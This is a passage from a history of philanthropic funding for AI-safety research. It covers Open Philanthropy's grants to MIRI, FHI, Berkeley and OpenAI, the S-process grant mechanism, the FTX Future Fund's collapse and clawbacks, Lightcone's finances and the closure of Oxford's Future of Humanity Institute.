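Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how Karnofsky lost faith in this guess. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in AI told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the problem, or afraid of looking silly, and had no particular refutation. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky thought the published criticisms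 were weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him. He concluded that the subject had no experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

This removed a reason to dismiss the danger, but it didn't show that the danger was real. Karnofsky's positive case depended on a forecast. In May 2016 he argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would be developed within 20 years. He thought a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident was unlikely, but that the stakes were high enough to justify the work.

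He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. To check, his team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But a few prominent researchers it suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were already somewhat sympathetic.

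### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

The foundation practised what Open Philanthropy called "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. If twenty grants each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a huge success, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Even an excellent set of grants would therefore often look like a waste of money, which makes it hard for anyone, including the donor, to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

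Most decisions depended on the judgement of one programme officer who knew the field well. Helen Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that an officer asked senior staff for permission before expressing "strong interest", so that applicants would not waste months on a hopeless proposal. The officer then sought approval once the details were clear. From 2017 senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40 per cent could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more, and the officer could spend the last 10 per cent with only basic checks. The foundation wrote the public case for each grant itself, which saved applicants paperwork.

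Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to run the AI programme, told an effective altruism audience that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but that the foundation could at least measure growth. But a bigger field is not necessarily more useful, and nobody could measure how much any of the grants reduced the danger.

These are the largest AI grants discussed here. The grants overlapped, so the yearly averages don't add up to a budget for any one year.

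| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's centre, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6m | 5 years | $1.1m |
| MIRI | 2016 | $0.5m | 1 year | $0.5m |
| FHI | March 2017 | £1.6m | Mostly for reserves | – |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30m | 3 years | $10m |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75m | 3 years | $1.25m |
| FHI | 2018 | Up to £13.4m | 3 years | Up to £4.5m |
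| MIRI | February 2019 | $2.7m | 2 years | $1.3m |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7.7m | 2 years | $3.9m |
| Russell's centre, Berkeley | January 2021 | $12.0m | 5 years | $2.4m |

### Why MIRI received only $500,000

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, it published an unusually frank assessment of MIRI's research. It had asked MIRI for its five best recent results. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the detailed reviews of four of them among themselves. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers of the same papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research plan, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

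The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. They judged that, as a whole, it was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to safety, especially if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

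The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 for one year because it did not fully trust its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem when almost nobody else did, and had described it in depth as early as 2001. It drew new people into the field and expected things to go wrong in ways that others overlooked. The foundation also thought MIRI's staff deserved some payment for the many hours they had spent on the review. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject. The foundation admitted that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one to signal its attitude accurately.

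MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time for discussion. If that was right, the review was poor evidence about the research. But a donor has little basis for funding work that only its authors can assess. MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as its largest to date, although it covered only about a quarter of the yearly budget.

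A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which multiplied its yearly support by two and a half and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom it did not name, had written a very positive review of one result, logical induction. It had also made enough other grants by then that a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The opinions of most of its advisers still left it sceptical. The favourable review helped bring about the increase, which is a lot of weight to give one opinion, though it is consistent with betting on hits.

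From 2019 a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of the foundation's grants to the largest effective altruist organisations. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and the foundation averaged the votes. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* says the foundation set up this process because its staff did not understand these organisations well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their money came from one source. The page also warns that other donors tended to overestimate how deeply the foundation investigated. The committee set the size of MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants, and the published explanations are a paragraph or two long. In 2016 the foundation had written that it was unlikely to keep funding MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The foundation's note on the 2020 grant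 offers no such case and says that the pros and cons looked much the same as before.

### Oxford and Berkeley

FHI was easier to support, because Open Philanthropy considered Bostrom's book the best strategic analysis of AI risk yet written. The foundation set aside £1 million of the first large grant for reserves, enough to run the institute for a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). This let Bostrom offer jobs before he knew whether the next academic grant would arrive. The foundation's main concern was that much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom. His salary was already secure, and he gave junior staff little guidance, so more money might achieve less than expected.

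The 2018 award was for up to £13.4 million, and the Oxford Martin School reported that £6 million of it was available immediately. The award supported research on biological threats, a group on AI governance led by Allan Dafoe, and a two-year programme for young researchers who had not yet chosen a specialism. The institute grew to about 40 people. But part of the money depended on the institute hiring staff, and the philosophy faculty, which employed them, could not process appointments fast enough and later froze hiring. Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent.

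Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI had a more conventional purpose. A well-known professor at a leading university would supervise doctoral students, who could later teach students of their own. Open Philanthropy expected such a centre to establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for other researchers to join. In 2021 it more than doubled its yearly support for the centre. Unlike MIRI, the centre had the advantage of being able to measure its output in students and publications, as academic groups usually do.

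### OpenAI, the board seat and the conflict of interest

The $30 million grant to OpenAI was twice the size of all four grants to MIRI combined. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the case for the grant depended mostly on the influence it would bring over OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation answered with a larger proposal under which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a laboratory that built advanced systems would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks.

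The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation would therefore be helping to pay two of its own advisers on Karnofsky's recommendation.

Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, so the two organisations were really exchanging approval. In his view, OpenAI gained the endorsement of a major safety funder, and Open Philanthropy gained a connection to a famous laboratory. He relied on OpenAI's announced pledges of $1 billion, but its nonprofit received only about $135 million in donations. If that total includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it, so the money did matter. This weakens Hoffman's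 argument about approval but makes the conflict of interest more serious.

In its defence, Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationships before anyone else did, owned no shares in OpenAI, and had consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Its supporters added that very few people understood both AI and its risks in 2017, and most of them knew one another. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI, and Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grants to FHI, had worked at FHI himself. A rule against personal ties would have excluded nearly everyone able to judge an application.

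That is a good reason to consult such people, but a weaker reason to let them decide. Disclosure helps readers discount a recommendation, but the foundation still has to make the decision. It could have asked someone without ties to Karnofsky's household to argue publicly against the grant, but the page doesn't mention any such step.

It is harder to judge whether the seat was worth the money, because board discussions are private and outsiders can't tell whether Karnofsky changed any important decision. The grant did make OpenAI more credible to people who worried about AI, some of whom went to work there. OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, after which a $30 million donor had much less to offer. The Amodeis left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Open Philanthropy did not renew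 the grant.

### What MIRI did with the money

Until 2017 MIRI concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and choose. Its work on logical induction addressed a problem with ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine may have the definition of π but not have had time to compute the billionth digit, and it still needs a sensible probability that the digit is 7.

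Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues solved a version of this in 2016 with an imaginary prediction market like Hanson's. Each $1 coupon is a bet that a mathematical statement can be proved, and its price is the machine's probability. The group called the market a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for coupons on "this digit of π is a 7", for digits nobody has calculated yet. A trader can sell one for every such digit. If about a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the trader collects 20 cents per coupon, pays out 10 on average, and profits without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price must settle near 10 cents. For the same reason, it must learn every pattern that a fast program could exploit. The proof includes a method for calculating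 the prices, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, collected the problems that remained. Shane Legg's formula for intelligence treats an agent and its environment as separate, like a player and a video game, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. For example, a robot that knows its own program might have to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. If it could prove that it would take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" would count as true in ordinary logic, because any "if" statement with a false first half does. The robot would rely on that statement and take the $5. People easily avoid this mistake, but nobody had a fully satisfactory theory of how a machine should avoid it.

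By then MIRI's main effort had moved elsewhere. In 2017 it began a new line of research that needed software engineers as well as mathematicians, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results secret unless it had a specific reason to publish them. The staff feared that a better understanding of how minds work would help others build dangerous AI sooner. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer, joined in 2018.

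The policy followed from MIRI's belief, which Jaan Tallinn also came to share, that safety research often makes AI more capable. If that is true, publishing everything is reckless. But secrecy also removed the main way for outsiders to find mistakes or judge the work. Open Philanthropy had struggled to assess MIRI's published research, and it made its largest grant to MIRI after the institute had stopped publishing most of its results.

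In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new line of research had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI did not explain in detail what it had tried, so other researchers could learn little from the failure. Garrabrant continued to publish, and in 2021 he proposed a new mathematical treatment of cause and effect.

### Gifts in cryptocurrency

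MIRI still had enough money after the announcement. MIRI (2020) had expected Open Philanthropy to provide $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, about 60 per cent of MIRI's budget. This implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than four times what MIRI had spent in 2015. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was supposed to provide about $1.46 million of the new grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The foundation later dropped the partnership, and other funders paid his share.

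Other cryptocurrency investors gave directly. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave MIRI about $764,000 in its 2017 fundraiser. In May 2021 he gave roughly $4.4 million more, and an anonymous supporter gave $15.6 million, the largest donation in MIRI's history, but allowed MIRI to spend only part of it each year until 2025. These donors did not require a research proposal or a committee's approval. Their gifts freed MIRI from depending on one foundation but left its funding dependent on cryptocurrency prices. The large gifts came when prices were high, regardless of how the research was going. Ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from about $8 to more than $700 during 2017 and passed $4,000 in May 2021.

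Buterin's biggest gift went to the Future of Life Institute. The makers of Shiba Inu, a coin that began as a joke, had sent him about half of all the coins as publicity. In 2021 he gave the institute some of them, worth about $665 million on paper, more than sixty times Musk's 2015 donation. Selling so many coins at once pushes the price down, so the institute could not count on having that much to spend.

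### Small grants and the Long-Term Future Fund

A large foundation is badly suited to funding a student who needs $20,000 to spend six months on a research idea. A grant officer may need as many hours to investigate that request as one for $500,000, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he was more short of staff time than money. Two other funders met much of the need for small grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, collects donations from the public, and a few part-time managers distribute them. Its median grant for AI safety was about $25,000 in the years to 2024, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. Typical grants paid for a few months of independent research, a course of study or a career change. MIRI's $100,000 grant in 2020 was unusually large. In April 2019 the managers recommended a $28,000 grant to give printed copies of *Harry Potter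 and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of mathematics olympiads. Donors disagreed strongly about whether this was a good idea.

The fund's managers could make risky grants to people who had no institutional backing, but like Open Philanthropy's staff, they often knew the applicants. The fund was also not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40 per cent of its money in 2022.

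### The S-process

Tallinn makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. Its median grant for AI safety has been about $100,000. He did not want to judge every application himself or hand the decision to one committee, so the fund uses a procedure called the S-process.

1. Several recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve of how valuable the next dollar would be, depending on how much the applicant has already received in the round.
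2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn and any other donors decide how much they trust each recommender, which determines how much money that person directs.
4. A computer program gives out the money in small amounts. Each amount from a recommender's share goes to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
5. The donors look at the result and may adjust it.

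Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, direct equal shares of the money and take turns giving out $50,000 at a time. A laboratory, a summer school and a journal have applied. Ann and Ben give these scores to each successive $50,000.

| Applicant | Ann: first, second, third | Ben: first, second, third |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Summer school | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Journal | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

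Ann gives her first $50,000 to the laboratory (10), and Ben gives his to the journal (9). They make the same choices on the next turn, because Ann still prefers the laboratory (7) to the school (6) and Ben still prefers the journal (7). If the round has only $200,000, it ends there, with $100,000 each for the laboratory and the journal and nothing for the school. If there is another $100,000, Ann gives $50,000 to the school (6), which she now values above a third payment to the laboratory (5). Ben then gives the school its second $50,000, which he scores at 4, above a third payment to the journal (3). All three applicants end up with $100,000.

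Open Philanthropy's committee would have divided the first $200,000 differently. If each member decided alone, Ann would give $150,000 to the laboratory and $50,000 to the school, while Ben would split the money equally between the school and the journal. Their votes average $75,000 each for the laboratory and the school, and $50,000 for the journal. Averaging favours applicants that everybody quite likes, while the S-process favours those that one person finds exciting, even if everyone else is unmoved.

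This suits a young field in which good ideas often look strange to most people, but it also means one mistaken enthusiast can more easily fund a bad project. Recommenders can also game the procedure. If Ann and Ben both love the same applicant, each has a reason to understate their score so that the other pays. Discussion may discourage this, since they would have to defend their scores to each other.

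### Academic studies of the field

Researchers outside the field have asked how far its money and its beliefs support each other. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this question in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied these habits in online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

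Ahmed and her colleagues found that recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthened each other. For example, a forum post may persuade a student that AI is the most important problem, and a career adviser then directs the student to a fellowship. The student's later research appears on the same forum, where the next student reads it. Members also move into companies, universities and government, and take the community's assumptions with them. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture before they accept its claims about which harms of AI matter most.

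The grants fit this picture quite well. Open Philanthropy relied on advisers from the organisations it supported, and Karnofsky feared an echo chamber. But the study has no comparison group. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also recruit students, award prizes and review one another's work, so these habits alone can't show that a field is unusually closed. The study describes how a belief spreads but doesn't establish whether it is true. Finding out whether money distorted the research would take a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of what researchers concluded before and after a large grant.

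In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, used the movement's own writings to argue that effective altruism had presented itself to the public as a campaign against poverty while its core members cared about AI and existential risk from the start. Karnofsky's recollections partly support her. In 2007 Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman were already telling him that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good. But he resisted the idea for years and published his objections in 2012, so at least for the movement's largest funder, the record fits a change of mind better than a hidden plan.

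## 2021 to 2025: the FTX collapse and the loss of support for rationalist groups

For most of 2022, AI safety seemed about to gain a second donor on the scale of Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away his whole fortune, once worth more than $22 billion. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), an article in *Fortune*, he often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give", the effective altruist idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating the money. His main fund for the long-term future lasted less than nine months. Then in 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped supporting parts of the rationality community.

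### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) offered up to $1 billion that year for work on safe AI, pandemics, better institutions and other long-term causes. Nick Beckstead ran the fund (*Nick Beckstead*, online profile). He was a former FHI researcher who had overseen much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. His colleagues at the fund included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the co-founder of Giving What We Can.

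The FTX Future Fund experimented with regranting, in which outsiders gave out its money. Its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21 regrantors, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use within about six months. The regrantors looked for projects themselves, and the fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants.

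Beckstead's team hoped that the regrantors would know of projects that a large foundation would never hear about. One regrantor came across a paper by a law student, Braden Leach, on the treaty against biological weapons, and proposed giving him $175,000 to work on biosecurity. The staff agreed within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. But the fund kept the list of regrantors private, so outsiders could not easily check whether regrantors were funding their friends.

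By June the programme had grown to more than 100 regrantors, over half of whom had not yet made a grant. In an update on the EA Forum, the staff reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The averages below use their rounded totals.

| Who chose the grants | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Staff, from over 1,700 applications to an open call | 69 | $26m | $377,000 |
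| Staff, from their own searches | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |

Grants that the staff found through their own searches therefore made up more than half the money. One of these grants gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a donor advisory group that listed Beckstead and MacAskill among its advisers.

AI received $20 million of the June total, about 15 per cent. The fund's public grants list suggests that AI safety had received about $32 million by August. At that pace the fund would have overtaken Open Philanthropy, which spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

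### Unpaid promises and demands for repayment

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX. The exchange could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Bankman-Fried's family foundation also put on hold the 2023 and 2024 payments of a $5 million grant to the news organisation ProPublica, which had already received the first part.

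Recipients who had already been paid soon risked having to return the money. Under American law, the people who wind up a bankrupt company can often reclaim gifts that it made in the previous two years if it was already insolvent, because it received nothing in exchange that could help pay its creditors. They can do this even if the recipient did not know that anything was wrong. The forum post *FTX Examiner Report* says that the FTX estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. The post's author also knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands for repayment.

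The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university research groups, returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back as much as it had received in 2022. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained to worried recipients.

The money had come from a company that was stealing from its customers, which is a strong reason to return it. But many charities had already spent it on the work it was meant for, so they had to repay the estate with money from other donors. The estate eventually recovered enough to pay customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly by selling FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic.

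### The settlement with Lightcone

Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong. It had received about $4 million in FTX grants, mainly for the website and for shared offices in Berkeley, and had spent nearly all of the money when FTX collapsed. Lightcone offered a large part of its remaining assets to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which refused the offer and sued.

The estate wanted $5 million, which it said had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley, according to a report by the news site Protos, reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Lightcone had bought the hotel for $16.5 million, renovated it for about $6 million and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes. Habryka says FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for the campus, though it had encouraged him to expand aggressively.

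In a fundraising appeal in late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that it had returned around half of its FTX money and spent another 15 per cent on legal fees. That left about 35 per cent for work it had already done. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Jaan Tallinn and the company that helps run his grantmaking provided $1.7 million for the settlement. Tallinn treated $1.29 million of this as an advance, which he would recover by withholding half of any later grant that his fund's recommenders awarded to Lightcone.

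### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Many of Alameda's first employees were effective altruists, and a large group of them quit together in 2018. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had broken with the movement, wrote that they had complained of extreme risks, heavy losses and a failure to separate investors' money from the firm's own. In the comments on the resignation letter, one person who had left Alameda disputed parts of this account but agreed about the appetite for risk. Another remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, and supposed they had thought it was an exaggeration.

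Habryka wrote in the same discussion that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, though none of them expected a huge fraud. They spoke only in confidence because they feared he would take revenge, while others in the movement publicly praised him for driving a Toyota Corolla. One commenter who had asked the movement's leaders about him in 2021 learned only that the split at Alameda had been bitter.

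Lightcone took Bankman-Fried's money anyway. Habryka had reasoned that if he accepted a grant from someone he considered immoral, better donors would have more left for other good causes. He also expected the money to come with fewer conditions. But he advised against borrowing from FTX to buy the hotel, because a loan would have tied Lightcone to Bankman-Fried for years. His argument for taking the grants left out the risk that Lightcone might have to repay them, and the fact that well-regarded recipients make a donor look respectable. As a partial remedy, another commenter suggested that recipients publicly state their reservations when they accept a grant.

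Some of the warning signs were public. American prosecutors had charged Ben Delo, an earlier cryptocurrency donor, in October 2020 with failing to guard his exchange against money laundering, and he pleaded guilty in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed "loss of major donors" among the risks in its official filings. The trustees of Our World in Data, a statistics website, turned down a Future Fund grant after their own checks. Kahn does not report what they found, so their refusal is weak evidence that outsiders could have detected the fraud, which professional investors had also missed.

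### Did the movement's ethics contribute?

Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it. Bankman-Fried's remarks lend this some support. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. He was willing to take it repeatedly. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would agree, since each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

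A commenter on the resignation letter argued that applying this reasoning to business is a mistake because it assumes that the worst result is zero, when a failed gamble can also hurt other people. If every dollar lost also does a dollar's worth of harm to customers, the expected result per dollar staked is 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 1 = 0.53, so even someone who cared only about averages should have kept the dollar.

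MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had deceived him and that anyone involved in fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He cited passages in which he and Ord had told readers not to do harm for the sake of a greater good. Kahn observed that one of their reasons was that scandals damage the cause. That reason is weak protection against fraud, because a person who expects never to be caught can decide that it doesn't apply.

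The former employee who had wanted Bankman-Fried in jail did not blame effective altruism. To this person, Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, though that guess deserves very little weight.

Many people with no interest in moral philosophy have committed cryptocurrency fraud, and nobody can know what Bankman-Fried would have done without that interest. The movement's practical help to him is easier to document. By his own account, it gave him his reason for going into finance. It also gave him many of his early staff and a reputation for generosity, and MacAskill tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he was ashamed if his ideas had helped create goodwill that "laundered fraud".

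### Good Ventures withdraws

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking, and would not enter new ones by default. The areas included parts of the rationality community, the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and the question of whether AI systems can have moral status. Good Ventures apologised to the recipients and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

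Moskovitz said in the online discussion that grants took his attention and energy as well as his money, because people held him responsible for whatever he funded. Open Philanthropy gave a financial reason for its own change of direction that year. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* said that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending its founders wanted, so Open Philanthropy had begun to work seriously with other donors.

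Habryka explained that Open Philanthropy now avoided anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation too much. It could not use Good Ventures money to fund a group that did almost any rationality community building, even if most of the group's work was something else. Lighthaven carried such a reputational risk. The Protos report described it as a venue for "various right-wing fringe groups", although outside organisers ran most of its events.

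Habryka objected that most of Open Philanthropy's own AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, agreed that the site had done a lot of good, but did not know whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed its support. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people working on catastrophic risks in 2020, asking what had helped them most. It estimated that a unit of impact cost $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Rose warned that such a survey mostly reaches people who benefited, so it is a poor measure of harm. And since volunteers write most of what appears on LessWrong, extra money might not improve it much.

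One reader of *An update from Good Ventures* defended Moskovitz by pointing out that he gave more to the reader's favourite causes than anyone else on Earth, both before and after the change. Moskovitz owed nobody a grant, but few other donors gave on his scale, so a group he preferred not to be associated with had almost nowhere else to apply. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a new funder for its work on insects until the end of 2026, but not for all its projects on other invertebrates and wild animals.

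Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger, later reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on AI moral status and a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and long-range strategy. He did not mention the rationality community. At the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was still not funding Lightcone.

### How Lightcone survived

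Lightcone had relied on FTX, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund. After it lost the first two and Tallinn held back half of his grants, Habryka estimated that Lightcone could count on about a sixth of its earlier funding. It cut its yearly budget from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each. The staff worked for half pay on average for six to eight months, while Habryka gave up his salary and donated about $300,000.

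In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. For $1,000, a donor could have their name on a plaque on a bench at Lighthaven. Habryka doubled the price when demand exceeded the supply of benches. He estimated that advertising on LessWrong would bring in only about $40,000 a year, against costs of over $1 million. The appeal had raised more than $2.1 million when it ended in January 2025, just above the $2 million that Lightcone needed to avoid shutting down or making very large cuts.

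Lighthaven nearly paid for itself in 2025, with income of $3.2 million and expenses of $3.6 million. Donors covered the difference, along with $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects and $1 million of mortgage interest postponed from 2024. In its next appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $2 million to continue in 2026 and said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Tallinn's fund offered to add 12.5 per cent to donations, down from the 25 per cent it would have offered without the deduction for the FTX settlement.

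### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone had also helped build the software for Tallinn's S-process. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a similar system open to any large donor, with a funding round planned every three months. Habryka expected about $20 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it. Moskovitz offered about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well. The Long-Term Future Fund and a related fund for AI risk promised about $2 million each, and most of the rest came from two anonymous donors.

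Donors may choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Habryka. If two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, suppose Tallinn, with $10 million, wants a project to receive $90,000, and Moskovitz, with $5 million, wants it to receive $120,000. Tallinn would pay $60,000 of the first $90,000 and Moskovitz would pay $30,000. Moskovitz would then pay the last $30,000 alone.

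No donor can block another's grant, so Moskovitz can share the cost of projects he likes while Tallinn pays for ones Moskovitz would rather avoid. Each donor pays a standard fee of 3 per cent for the platform, which would be $150,000 on $5 million. Moskovitz would therefore be paying for a service run by the organisation that Good Ventures had decided not to fund. Habryka set 23 October 2026 as the date for the first recommendations.

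## 2018 to 2024: how the Future of Humanity Institute closed

In October 2019 FHI had about 40 staff and, after Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant, more money than ever. It closed in April 2024 with much of that grant unspent. The decisive event came in 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy told the institute to stop hiring and raising money. People who were there still disagree about why the faculty did this.

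FHI was liveliest just before the pandemic. Researchers could set up their own teams, on subjects from engineered diseases to the ethics of population size, and they squeezed desks into every corner. Sandberg recalls that he often did not reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversation.

### Friction with the faculty

Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom told him that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them with someone similar 40 years later. FHI wanted to hire quickly whenever a new question came up. Sandberg writes that FHI could hardly ever appoint a senior researcher from another discipline, and that the demand for conventional credentials sometimes stopped it from hiring people from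 under-represented groups.

Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had first volunteered to do office chores, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days. An FHI administrator coined "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work.

FHI also annoyed the faculty. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough says the institute bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. These were small offences, but an employer is responsible for its employees' data and safety, so the faculty had some reason to mind.

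Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. In 2019 the staff listed things that might destroy the institute in a private document and voted on them. Many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another popular answer was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents.

### The freeze

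The faculty imposed the freeze in 2020 and made occasional exceptions after negotiation. A freeze is especially damaging to an institute that relies on short contracts. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, and a third of the contracts end each year. If it extends 30 per cent of those that are ending, which is Sandberg's estimate for FHI, it must recruit about nine people a year to stay the same size. If it can't recruit, only 12 of the 40 are left after three years. Sandberg concedes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

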